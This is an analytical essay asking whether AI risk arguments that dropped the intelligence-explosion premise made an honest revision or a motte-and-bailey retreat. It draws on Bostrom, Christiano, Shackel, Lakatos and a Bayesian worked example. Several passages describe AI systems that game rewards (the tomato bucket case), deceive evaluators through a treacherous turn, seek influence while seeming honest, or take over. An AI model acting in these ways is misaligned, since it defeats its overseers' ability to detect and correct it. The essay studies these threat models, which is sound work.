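# Dropping the Intelligence Explosion from AI Risk Arguments: Honest Revision or Motte-and-Bailey?

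## Sudden and gradual AI takeoff: the background to the dispute

Some researchers and philosophers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. The best-known early versions of this argument depended on an intelligence explosion, in which an AI learns to improve AI, each improvement speeds up the next, and one system soon becomes far more capable than anyone who might have stopped it. Many later versions instead assume that AI improves step by step as companies train it with more computing power, and they reach much the same conclusion. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), for instance, does not mention a sudden jump in any of its six premises.

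People kept warning about AI risk after dropping the intelligence explosion as a premise. The philosopher William MacAskill remarked on the change in a podcast interview, saying that many of the most prominent people were "no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments". He meant Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set out the explosion-based argument at length. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that quotes him, gives a milder explanation, that people had only become less confident in one particular kind of jump. The disagreement is partly about evidence and motives, but a surprising amount of it comes from writers using "slow" and "takeoff" to mean several different things.

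### Misalignment and takeoff

Both kinds of argument start from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the catastrophic arguments, describes a minor case in which an agent rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. Thorstad points out that a system that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would also count as misaligned, so misalignment alone does not imply disaster. An argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger kind of misalignment, such as a system that cares so little about human disempowerment that it would accept it in order to reach some other goal.

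Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has happened are generally ambiguous. A takeoff's length matters because it determines how much time people have to find and correct mistakes. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers currently find a jailbreak and patch it in the next version, and they could keep doing so in a slow takeoff. In a fast one, they might have to fix every such flaw before release, because the system could become too powerful to modify safely before a patch was ready.

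### The explosion, from Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad quotes the passage as the best-known source of the idea that self-improving machines will soon leave humans far behind. But the passage gives no timetable, so an explosion that took a century would also fit Good's description.

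The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that AI takeoff could be sudden. He debated the economist Robin Hanson in a long series of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is a sound effect for a very sudden intelligence explosion. In his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky compared two ways of holding a bond. An investor's earnings grow linearly (*y = mt*) if the interest is spent, but exponentially (*dy/dt = my*) if it is reinvested, because growth then depends on what has already accumulated. An AI that rewrites its own thinking creates a similar feedback loop, which Yudkowsky held should either "peter out rapidly" or "go FOOM". He argued that a gradual takeoff would need a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a target he called the soft takeoff keyhole.

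He did not commit to any formula, but a slightly more general equation shows what he had in mind: *dy/dt = my^p*, where *y* is an AI's ability and *p* measures how strongly ability feeds back into further ability.

- If *p* is below 1, ability keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls.
- If *p* is exactly 1, growth is exponential.
- If *p* is above 1, growth is hyperbolic: the growth rate itself keeps rising, and on paper *y* reaches infinity at a finite date.

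Steady exponential growth therefore requires a precise balance. But a reader objected under the post that *m* can take any value in the bond equation, so nothing in it marks a border between fast and slow. That seems right for the bond equation, since an exponential with a small *m* grows slowly for a very long time. Another reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a soft takeoff while also saying that nobody could calculate the trajectory. He answered that estimating the size of a target is a different problem from predicting a path, and that an AI was unlikely to hit "the human timescale keyhole". He did not measure how narrow the keyhole is. He supported his claim mostly with analogies to the small anatomical difference between chimpanzees and humans, and to a uranium pile that goes critical when someone adds a little more uranium.

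Self-improvement was only one of his reasons to expect a jump. He also thought that a stalled AI might start advancing again by taking over poorly defended computers across the Internet, and that hardware was so far ahead of AI theory that getting the theory right could produce a "huge, discontinuous jolt".

According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a takeoff more like the agricultural or industrial revolution, with many people's inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. His favourite counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 1960s, Engelbart's team set out to build computer tools that would help it build better tools, about as close to deliberate self-improvement as anyone had come. The team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s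 and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community, so a small team with a few big insights does not get very far.

Bostrom's book set the terms that people still use to discuss takeoff speed. He classified takeoffs by the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, with minutes to days counting as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. In his model, the rate of improvement equals optimization power (the effort going into making the system smarter) divided by recalcitrance (how much the problem resists that effort). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains that the decisive moment is the crossover, after which most of the effort comes from the AI itself. Bostrom expected effort to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff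 was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. His wider argument, that the first superintelligence may gain a lead large enough to dominate the world, builds on that estimate.

In Bostrom's hyperbolic model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold before month 18, and approaches infinity at month 18. If it instead doubled every two years, Thorstad calculates, growing a thousandfold would take twenty years. Extrapolations of hyperbolic curves have a poor record. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect population to level off at around 11 billion. Growth in AI might flatten out early or late, and the shape of the curve so far does not show which.

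### Fast is not the same as discontinuous

A discontinuity is a sudden jump in AI capability, or in its rate of growth, that breaks the earlier trend. Speed is how quickly the change happens. People often confuse the two, partly because Yudkowsky's "foom" scenario was both sudden and fast. But a continuous takeoff can also be fast, and *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

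Older technologies show that progress can be fast without being discontinuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses guns as its ordinary case. The first guns were worse than crossbows, many inventors improved them piece by piece, and progress sped up enormously during the industrial revolution without ever jumping. Nuclear weapons did arrive in a jump. A chain reaction does not start until all the parts are in place, so there was no weapon half as good a few years earlier. A jump could also be followed by slow progress, if an unexpected breakthrough produced human-level AI overnight but anything much better took decades more.

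Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the gradual view its standard definition in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, reasoning that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build and use slightly worse AI first, and that AI will already transform the world.

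Even a "slow" takeoff would be much faster than current economic growth. The world economy now grows about 3 percent a year, a rate that doubles output in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires 19 percent annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent. Christiano thought it would probably take years to get from AI that could produce 50 percent annual growth to AI that could produce 100 percent.

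Even the four-year doubling might not feel like much of a warning. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* imagines that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour and that its output triples every year. With human output fixed at 100, the years around the point where AI catches up look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | 1 | 101 | – |
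| 3 years before | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 years before | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 1 year before | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| AI matches humans | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 1 year after | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output rises by 98 percent over the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output makes that a full doubling, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition. Yet two years before AI matches the whole human workforce, it adds about a tenth to the economy, and growth has just reached 7 percent. If AI output quadrupled each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was half of human output. The economy would have grown by only about half in the preceding four years, so the takeoff would count as fast. In this simple model, the border between slow and fast takeoff is near a tripling of AI output per year.

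Authors also use the labels differently. A three-year takeoff would be moderate for Bostrom and soft according to *AI Takeoff*, an online reference page that uses that term for self-improvement over years or decades. It could easily be slow for Christiano, who was measuring the world economy rather than the distance from human-level AI to superintelligence. Christiano also said in an interview that people in the alignment field roughly agreed that very rapid progress would follow human-level AI, but disagreed about how much the world would already have changed by then. So a slow takeoff, at least in his sense, can still include an intelligence explosion.

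### Why scaling made gradual progress the natural assumption

Scaling is the practice of making AI more capable by training it with more computing power ("compute") and more data, helped by better algorithms. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes scaling laws in which performance follows a power law, so each doubling of a key input brings a consistent fractional improvement. The inputs have also grown steadily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year.

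Growth in compute alone understates the trend, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three approximate annual growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware, and 3 for algorithmic efficiency. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold annual increase in "effective compute". They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the true rate could be well above or below this.

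Researchers can even estimate the test score to expect from a given compute budget. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best scores developers could realistically reach on six benchmarks with a given amount of training compute. Such estimates would be of little use if capabilities improved in leaps unrelated to inputs such as compute.

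This differs greatly from the 2008 picture, in which powerful hardware was already available and only the right idea was missing. If capability follows compute, and compute grows by a fairly steady factor, then every impressive model has a slightly less impressive predecessor that people are already using. Earlier models also use up the spare resources that were supposed to fuel a jump. Bostrom had suggested that a human-level AI might improve very quickly by reading the Internet. In 2014, a member of the reading group asked why such a system would not have read most of the Internet already, while it was still stupid. Language models were later trained on much of the Internet while they were still below human level.

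The gradual view predates scaling laws. Hanson had argued for gradual change in 2008, and Christiano's essay appeared two years before the 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues that most writers now cite for scaling laws. Christiano based his argument on how technologies usually develop. Scaling laws later put numbers on that expectation, and forecasters built it into their models. In Tom Davidson's framework, which he explains in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, capabilities rise continuously with training compute and work on algorithms, so he mostly assumes continuity rather than discovering it. Takeoff in his framework is still quick. It takes about three years to go from AI that can do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman AI follows within another year.

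Smooth averages can also hide abrupt changes in particular skills. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once users prompted them to work step by step. A regular trend doesn't rule out a later explosion either. Genewein and colleagues note that if AI speeds up AI research, growth could become hyperbolic, though they expect practical limits to slow it long before it became infinite. They leave open when those limits would take effect.

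### What the shift might have been

Critics who call the shift a motte-and-bailey say that people who could no longer defend the explosion retreated to a safer claim and kept the old conclusion. The shift could equally have been an honest update, in which researchers saw how AI was actually developing and revised their forecasts. Or perhaps the argument never needed an explosion, and dropping it removed a vivid story but left the reasons for worry unchanged. Few individuals may even have changed their minds, because one group made the explosion-based argument and a partly different group later made the gradual one.

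## How to tell a motte-and-bailey from an honest revision

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel introduced the term "motte and bailey doctrine" in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005), which accused postmodernist philosophers of dodging refutation. The name comes from a type of medieval castle. The motte is a stone tower on a mound, and the bailey is the land around it, enclosed by a ditch or other barrier. The residents would rather live in the bailey, because the tower is dark and damp. The ditch is enough to hold off a few raiders, but when a large force attacks, the residents retreat to the tower until the attackers give up, and then return to the bailey.

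The bailey is a bold claim that its proponents want but can only weakly defend, and the motte is a modest claim that they can easily defend but don't much want. Shackel described the movement between them as "systematic vacillation". The proponents exploit the bold claim while nobody objects and fall back on the modest one when somebody does.

One of Shackel's main examples is Michel Foucault's claim that "truth is already power", which sounds like a radical discovery. Foucault also wrote that people should understand "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel replaced "truth" with this definition throughout the passage containing the claim, which left some fairly mundane remarks about social institutions. Shackel argued that if Foucault meant the procedures, he wasn't talking about truth, and if he did mean truth, his theory makes any belief true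 so long as a society manufactures it, including the belief that the sun goes round the earth.

The blogger Scott Alexander popularized the idea in *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, a November 2014 post on Slate Star Codex. In his version, someone makes a bold statement, claims when challenged to have meant something obvious, and returns to the bold statement once the argument is over. One of his examples closely resembles the dispute about AI. Some people said a "singularity" was certain, defining it as a time when technology is too different to imagine. Hardly anyone would deny that technology will probably get weird. But Alexander complained that the rest of the time, these people used the word for a specific intelligence explosion scenario, which is far less certain.

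### What the charge requires

To justify a charge of motte-and-bailey, a critic has to identify two distinct claims, one bold and one modest, and show that the same speaker, or a group with a shared doctrine, relies on both. The critic also has to show that the speaker or group returns to the bold claim once opponents stop challenging it.

A permanent retreat doesn't meet the last condition. Someone who gives up a bold claim, says so, and never uses it again has lost an argument and admitted it. Returning to the claim years later with better evidence, and defending it when challenged, isn't a motte-and-bailey either.

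In one passage, Shackel gave a looser test, writing that a theory may qualify if it has a defensible but dull core surrounded by exciting, weakly defended claims. Almost every unsettled field would pass that test, since most have a few secure results and a lot of speculation. He also called the diagnosis "invariably fatal", which seems too strong. One supporter may have to abandon a claim that a better-informed one could defend, and catching someone in the manoeuvre does not show that the bold claim is false.

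In a 2014 post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, Shackel responded to what he saw as misuse of his term. He wrote that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is, strictly speaking, neither a fallacy nor a kind of equivocation, though many had called it one or the other. It isn't a fallacy because a fallacy is a bad argument, and a doctrine is a body of propositions. It isn't equivocation because people can usually move from the bold propositions to the modest ones without changing the meaning of any word. But such a doctrine does make fallacies easy to commit, the crudest of which he wrote as "Motte, therefore Bailey". An AI example would be "AI systems sometimes pursue goals that nobody intended, therefore a superintelligence will probably kill everyone". The first half is well documented, but the second does not follow from it.

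The distinction between a motte-and-bailey fallacy and a motte-and-bailey doctrine affects whether critics can accuse a whole movement. People often defend themselves by saying that the bold claim and the modest claim came from different people. Shackel accepted this defence against a charge of fallacy, since a fallacy has to occur in a single argument. He rejected it for a doctrine, because when people declare that they belong to the same school, some can advance the bailey "under the cover provided by others who defend the Motte".

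That seems right when there is one school with one doctrine, but AI risk may not be like that. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that there is "no standard argument to respond to" and no single text that unifies the AI safety community. As critics of that community, they have no reason to make it look harder to accuse. Its members have also disagreed in public for years. A critic who takes Yudkowsky's "foom" as the bailey and Christiano's slow takeoff as the motte has found two people with different views, neither of whom has retreated. To show that the movement is guilty, the critic would need evidence that it uses the gradual argument as cover for the explosion, in the way Shackel described. For example, an organisation might use the explosion in its fundraising letters and answer sceptical academics with the gradual argument.

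Without such evidence, the critic risks what Alexander called weak-manning, attacking a real but unrepresentative opponent. He considered it the mirror image of the motte-and-bailey, because the critic swaps a strong position for a weaker one that is easier to attack, whereas someone using a motte-and-bailey swaps a weak position for a stronger one that is easier to defend. Two people who know both terms can therefore accuse each other indefinitely. Alexander advised naming the specific proposition in dispute instead of arguing about labels. In *Commentary on Shackel*, a response to an early conference version of the idea, the rhetoric professor Randy Harris (2003) worried that people could use the accusation to avoid real debate, by distorting an opponent's view and understanding only as much of it as they needed to attack it.

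### Keeping the conclusion and changing the premise

Dropping the intelligence explosion doesn't fit the motte-and-bailey pattern well, because it removes a premise but leaves the conclusion unchanged. In Foucault's case, by contrast, the claim itself shrinks from a theory of truth to some remarks about institutions. "Gradual progress could end in human extinction" is not a truism, so it makes a poor motte. A better candidate is "advanced AI could be dangerous", which few people dispute. The charge of motte-and-bailey therefore works best against someone who argues that catastrophe is probable, defends only the possibility of harm when challenged, and then returns to the stronger claim.

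Critics who point to the unchanged conclusion usually suspect that its defenders started with the conclusion and will supply whatever premises it needs, which is a different charge from motte-and-bailey. Philosophers of science have long thought about this problem, because scientists also keep their favourite theories when predictions fail.

The best-known treatment is by Imre Lakatos, who taught at the London School of Economics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), he thought that the thing to judge was a research programme, a series of theories that share a "hard core" of central claims. Around the core is a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which are the extra assumptions that scientists need before they can predict anything. Newton's laws alone do not say what will appear in the night sky. Astronomers also have to assume the positions,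 masses and speeds of the planets. When a prediction fails, the logic looks like this:

1. If the hard core and the auxiliary hypotheses are all true, astronomers will observe *O*.
2. They do not observe *O*.
3. So at least one of the claims in step 1 is false.

When a prediction fails, we can't tell by logic alone which of the assumptions behind it is wrong. Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably keep a theory's core claims and change its auxiliary assumptions. If a planet strays from its predicted path, astronomers look for an unseen body pulling on it before they reject Newton's theory of gravity. In the AI case, the core might be the claim that misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and the speed of takeoff might be an auxiliary assumption. Replacing that assumption while keeping the core would then be normal scientific practice.

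Lakatos still judged revisions by their predictions. He called a programme progressive if each new version predicts something that earlier versions, rival programmes and common opinion would not lead anyone to expect, and if some of those predictions come true. His model case was Halley's use of Newton's theory to predict when and where a comet would return. A degenerating programme makes no new predictions, or its new predictions keep failing. Lakatos's example was Marxism, which predicted that the working class would become poorer and that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrially developed society. Living standards rose instead, and the revolution came in Russia. Marxists explained each failure, but Lakatos objected that they had "cooked up" every explanation after the event.

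Lakatos's standard is lenient. Scientists may hold on to a core for a while before they have a new testable version, and a degenerating programme can recover, so any verdict is provisional. Someone who gave up the intelligence explosion would not have needed a finished replacement immediately. But an argument about existential catastrophe cannot be tested by its main prediction, as Newton's theory was by the return of Halley's comet, because nobody would be around to check the result. Critics have to examine what the argument implies about weaker AI systems that arrive earlier.

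### Deflationary revision

In a chapter of *Here be Dragons* that grew out of a paper with Johan Braeckman, Maarten Boudry (2011) examines how revision goes wrong. The two studied immunising strategies, which are arguments that make a belief system more or less invulnerable to evidence and criticism. In one, which they call deflationary revision, people make a claim that seems specific and exciting, then reinterpret it to say less when it becomes hard to defend.

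The Jehovah's Witnesses expected the Second Coming in 1873–74. When it failed to happen, they argued that Christ had returned on time as an invisible spirit. Freud claimed that repressed libido, by which he clearly meant something sexual, was the root of all neuroses. The "war neuroses" that followed the First World War did not fit, so he widened "libido" to cover a general kind of self-love. Boudry equates this kind of revision with Shackel's retreat to the motte. He also borrows the philosopher André Kukla's term for the retreat, a "reverse switcheroo". In an ordinary switcheroo, someone gives good arguments for a weak claim and then pretends to have established a strong one. Kukla thought that someone could maintain an indefensible position forever by alternating switcheroos and reverse switcheroos.

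In both of Boudry's examples, the Witnesses' date and Freud's term, the wording stayed the same but lost its content. Openly replacing a sudden takeoff with a gradual one is different, because the new premise has content of its own. It implies, for instance, that people will be using somewhat weaker systems before the dangerous ones arrive. Someone would be doing what Freud did if they kept predicting an "intelligence explosion" but let the phrase mean any large improvement over any length of time.

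Most cases will be less clear than Freud's. Boudry admits that an amendment can look respectable at first, and that there is often no clear point at which it becomes an immunising strategy.

Replacing a premise is good practice when the new premise also has to be tested against evidence. Suppose an engineer says that a bridge is unsafe because its cables have rusted. An inspection finds that the rust is superficial, and she then says that the bridge is unsafe because its bolts are too small. The council might be skeptical, but it should still measure the bolts, since her second argument could be correct even if her dislike of the bridge led her to it. The council would have better grounds for suspicion if she refused to say what size the bolts should be, or kept telling newspapers that the rust made the bridge unsafe.

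*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* openly narrows the hypothesis. The abstract dismisses the most extreme takeoff scenarios as highly improbable and defends a smaller claim, that self-improvement could change the capabilities of AI models within a short time in ways that matter for safety. Readers can see what the author has given up and can object if the author later relies on it.

### Five tests

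Shackel's definition and the philosophy of science together suggest five questions to ask about anyone who has changed their argument and kept their conclusion.

1. Did they name the premise they dropped? Readers can check this in print. The clearest case is a sentence such as "I used to argue this, and I no longer do". Silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who never relied on the premise has nothing to announce.

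2. Does the new argument have independent support? The replacement should rest on evidence that could persuade a person who did not already accept the conclusion. It also helps if the argument existed before the old one ran into trouble. There is a trap here, since evidence that AI progress is gradual supports only the new premise about speed. It does nothing to show that gradual progress is dangerous.

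3. Did their confidence and demands change to match? If the explosion carried much of the weight, losing it should alter how probable they think catastrophe is, when they expect it, or what they want governments to do. Having exactly the same estimate and the same policies after a large change of argument calls for an explanation. There may be a good one, such as new evidence that pushed in the other direction.

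4. Does the bold claim return? Shackel's definition depends on this more than on any of the other questions. Time is not the only thing to watch, because people can make both claims in the same week to different audiences. A reader who commented on the Practical Ethics post described cranks who tell the public conspiracy theories about vaccines, but tell experts only that they have "concerns".

5. Does the new version risk being wrong? It should rule out something that people could observe before any catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues put this complaint in their title when they called the stories of doom unfalsifiable. An argument that fits fast progress, slow progress and no progress equally well gives critics nothing to check. But vagueness is a fault in the theory, and a person can be vague for decades without ever retreating or returning.

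The answers will rarely all support the same conclusion. Boudry has since become sceptical of trying to catch people in fallacies. In an essay excerpted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he describes looking for clear-cut fallacies in real life and finding few. He writes that bad arguments tend to have the same form as good ones, and that there is almost always a continuum between them. Similarly, an honest revision and a motte-and-bailey retreat can look identical at the time. It therefore makes more sense to ask how much each piece of evidence should change an observer's view than to look for proof.

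### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer starts with even odds that a speaker has made a tactical retreat rather than honestly revised their view. The observer can use Bayes' rule to update those odds, multiplying them by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the speaker is retreating divided by its probability if the speaker is honest.

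The observer first learns that the speaker kept the same conclusion after dropping the premise. Suppose this happens in 90 percent of retreats and 30 percent of honest revisions. The observer then finds that the speaker had named the dropped premise in print, which happens in, say, 15 percent of retreats and 60 percent of honest revisions.

| Evidence | Probability if retreating | Probability if honest | Likelihood ratio | Odds of retreat to honest revision |
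|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 1 to 1 |
| Conclusion unchanged | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| Dropped premise named in print | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 3 to 4 |

The probability of a retreat is 75 percent after the first step and 3/7, or about 43 percent, after the second. The unchanged conclusion is some evidence of a retreat, but one published admission outweighs it. If the observer had searched the record properly and found no admission, the second ratio would have been 0.85/0.4, and the probability of a retreat would have risen to about 86 percent.

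Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. Among honest revisers, those who keep their conclusion must be as likely to name the dropped premise as those who change it, and the same must hold among retreaters. This may well be false. Honest revisers who keep the conclusion might feel obliged to explain why, and so name the premise more often. If 80 percent of them name it, rather than 60, the final probability of a retreat drops to 36 percent. Or they might think the premise never mattered and see no reason to mention it. If only 40 percent name it, the probability rises to 53 percent.

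The conclusion also depends heavily on the starting odds. Together the two pieces of evidence multiply the odds by only 3/4, so an observer who began at 4 to 1 in favour of a retreat would end at 3 to 1, still 75 percent confident. Two people who agree about everything in the table could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the speaker because they started with different odds.

The most questionable number is probably the 0.3. It means that most honest people would change their conclusion after dropping this premise, which is reasonable only if the conclusion depended heavily on it. If the case for catastrophe barely needed an explosion, perhaps 90 percent of honest revisers would keep their conclusion too. The first ratio would then be 1, the unchanged conclusion would be no evidence of a retreat, and the published admission would bring the probability down to 20 percent.

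## Comparing the two arguments premise by premise

Writing both arguments out as premises is the easiest way to see how heavily Bostrom's argument depended on the intelligence explosion. But "the gradual argument" is several arguments, some much more like Bostrom's than others.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom did not number his premises in *Superintelligence*, but the argument goes roughly like this:

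1. People will build an AI of about human ability, and AI will become superintelligent soon afterwards, within anything from minutes to a few years.
2. The first superintelligence will be so far ahead of its rivals that it may gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence might not value anything that people value. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
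4. Whatever its final goal, a superintelligence will probably have reason to acquire resources, because resources help with almost everything. This is the instrumental convergence thesis.
5. Human beings consist of useful matter, and they depend on many other resources to survive.
6. People will not be able to find and fix the problem by trial and error. A misaligned AI may take a treacherous turn, behaving well in tests while it is weak and acting on its own goals once nobody can stop it, and that first serious failure will be final.
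7. So existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

The sudden jump is in premise 1. It supports the claims about one system's lead (premise 2) and about trial and error (premise 6). The premises about goals and resources don't depend on how quickly AI develops.

An argument map of the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, gives the explosion a smaller role. Self-improvement appears there only as a reason to think that superintelligence is a serious possibility this century. The case for a takeover rests on orthogonality, instrumental convergence and a "superpower" premise that a superintelligence could bring any resource on Earth, including people, under its control. But a system surrounded by others nearly as capable could not seize everything, however clever it was. So the map still relies on one system jumping far ahead of the rest, but as part of the superpower premise.

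Tom Adamczewski wrote *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) while at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre that Bostrom ran. He argued that Bostrom's book needs a discontinuity to support three claims: that one system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, that trial and error would fail, and that a treacherous turn was likely. Without those claims, he thought, the book would not support its conclusion that catastrophe is likely.

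His reasoning is easy to follow if we imagine AI improving gradually instead. The leading system always has rivals that are almost as good, so it can't dominate them. Engineers make their mistakes on weak systems, where mistakes are survivable, and learn from them. Before any AI is good enough to deceive its makers, weaker ones should try and fail.

### Does it need a jump, or only speed?

Adamczewski's case is weaker for the decisive strategic advantage than for the other two claims. A 2020 blog summary of the fifth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* quotes his view that the leading project might get such an advantage "even if the takeoff is not fast". Bostrom expected steep growth once AI did most of the work of improving AI, so a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

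How much a lead matters depends on how quickly capability doubles. If it doubles every *T* months, a project with a lead of *L* months is 2^(*L*/*T*) times as capable as its nearest rival. A six-month lead makes the project 1.4 times as capable if capability doubles every year, 64 times if it doubles every month, and about 67 million times if it doubles every week. Growth is smooth in all three cases, so a short doubling time can make a lead decisive without a discontinuity.

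The doubling time would have to be very short, though. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group discussion of the chapter, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano commented that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output. A six-month lead gives a 10,000-fold advantage over the runner-up only if productivity doubles about every two weeks. A company that already spends $100 billion would need only a 100-fold increase to reach the same size, but that still requires doubling about every four weeks.

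Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can steal from it or concentrate on its armies. Christiano replied that a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to get away with stealing everyone else's. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised people, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

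Kokotajlo (2019) disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, arguing from historical analogies. One case he defended in the reading group was the Spanish conquest of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men brought down empires of millions. Others had pointed out that the Spanish had help from epidemics and many local rebels. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have local allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a world war. That shows how a small group might win without an enormous lead, but we can infer little from two successful conquests about how often such a group would succeed. Kokotajlo himself described his essay as, at best, one argument among many.

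The treacherous turn doesn't strictly need a jump either. In the passage that introduces it, reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines driverless trucks and military drones that make fewer mistakes as they get smarter, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a new AI in a sealed environment, where its behaviour becomes more reassuring as its intelligence is "gradually increased", but it turns on them after they let it out.

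This story involves no sudden jump before the release, but it does require that, before making any clumsy bids for power, the AI become good at judging when one would fail. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who summarised the essay in a comment under Adamczewski's post, thought gradual progress would presumably expose such attempts. Carlsmith is less sure. He suggests that the ability to see the benefits of power may be very similar to the ability to see the risk of getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy attempts could be very short or never happen, even while capabilities in general rise smoothly.

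### The gradual arguments

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) keeps misalignment as the source of danger but drops the scenario in which one system surprises its creators and quickly takes over. He thought failure would probably look different and described it in two parts.

The first part is about measurement: trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whatever works. It can't use the same method to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided correctly. Machine learning is trial and error on a huge scale, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well we pursue goals we can measure and how well we pursue those we can't. Law enforcement, for example, would drive down complaints, eventually by suppressing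 them and hiding its own failures. People would notice such problems and choose better measures for a while, until the system became too complicated for them to understand. They might never all agree that things had gone wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer.

In the second part, AI systems seek influence for themselves. Training searches through huge numbers of possible strategies and keeps the ones that score well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because pleasing its trainers is a good way to gain it. Christiano did not know how often this would happen, but he found it very plausible that it would happen by default. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest might not help, since this would also reward systems that are good at seeming honest. These systems would make themselves useful for as long as doing so helped them gain influence.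 Then, during a crisis such as a war or a serious cyberattack, so many automated systems might fail together that humans could never recover. Humans could therefore lose control suddenly even if AI capabilities grew gradually.

This may not be the same conclusion as Bostrom's. Adamczewski noted that Christiano and Katja Grace, who made a similar case, seemed agnostic about whether the harms they described were existential. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano guessed that failing to align AI would make the future about 10 percent worse in expectation, and added that he had made the number up. A 10 percent loss in expectation could mean a one-in-ten chance of losing everything, or the certain loss of a tenth of the future's value, which would be terrible but would not be extinction.

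Two more recent arguments don't depend on AI systems seeking power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. As AI replaces people, that reason weakens, even if no AI tries to take over. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive risks, such as a superintelligence seizing control, with accumulative ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions to elections, markets and public trust interact and make society less resilient, until a modest shock sets off a cascade of failures.

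Christiano and Carlsmith still need substitutes for the steps that the jump used to support:

| Step that relied on a jump | What replaces it | How strong the replacement is |
|---|---|---|
| One system gets far ahead of its rivals | AI systems together get far ahead of humans | Strong on power, but misalignment must now be widespread |
| The first serious failure is final | Early fixes hide the fault, and later ones cost too much | Moderate, because it depends on how companies and governments behave |
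| A weak AI hides its goals until it can win | AI systems learn to avoid detection before they try anything serious | Moderate, because some clumsy attempts should come first |

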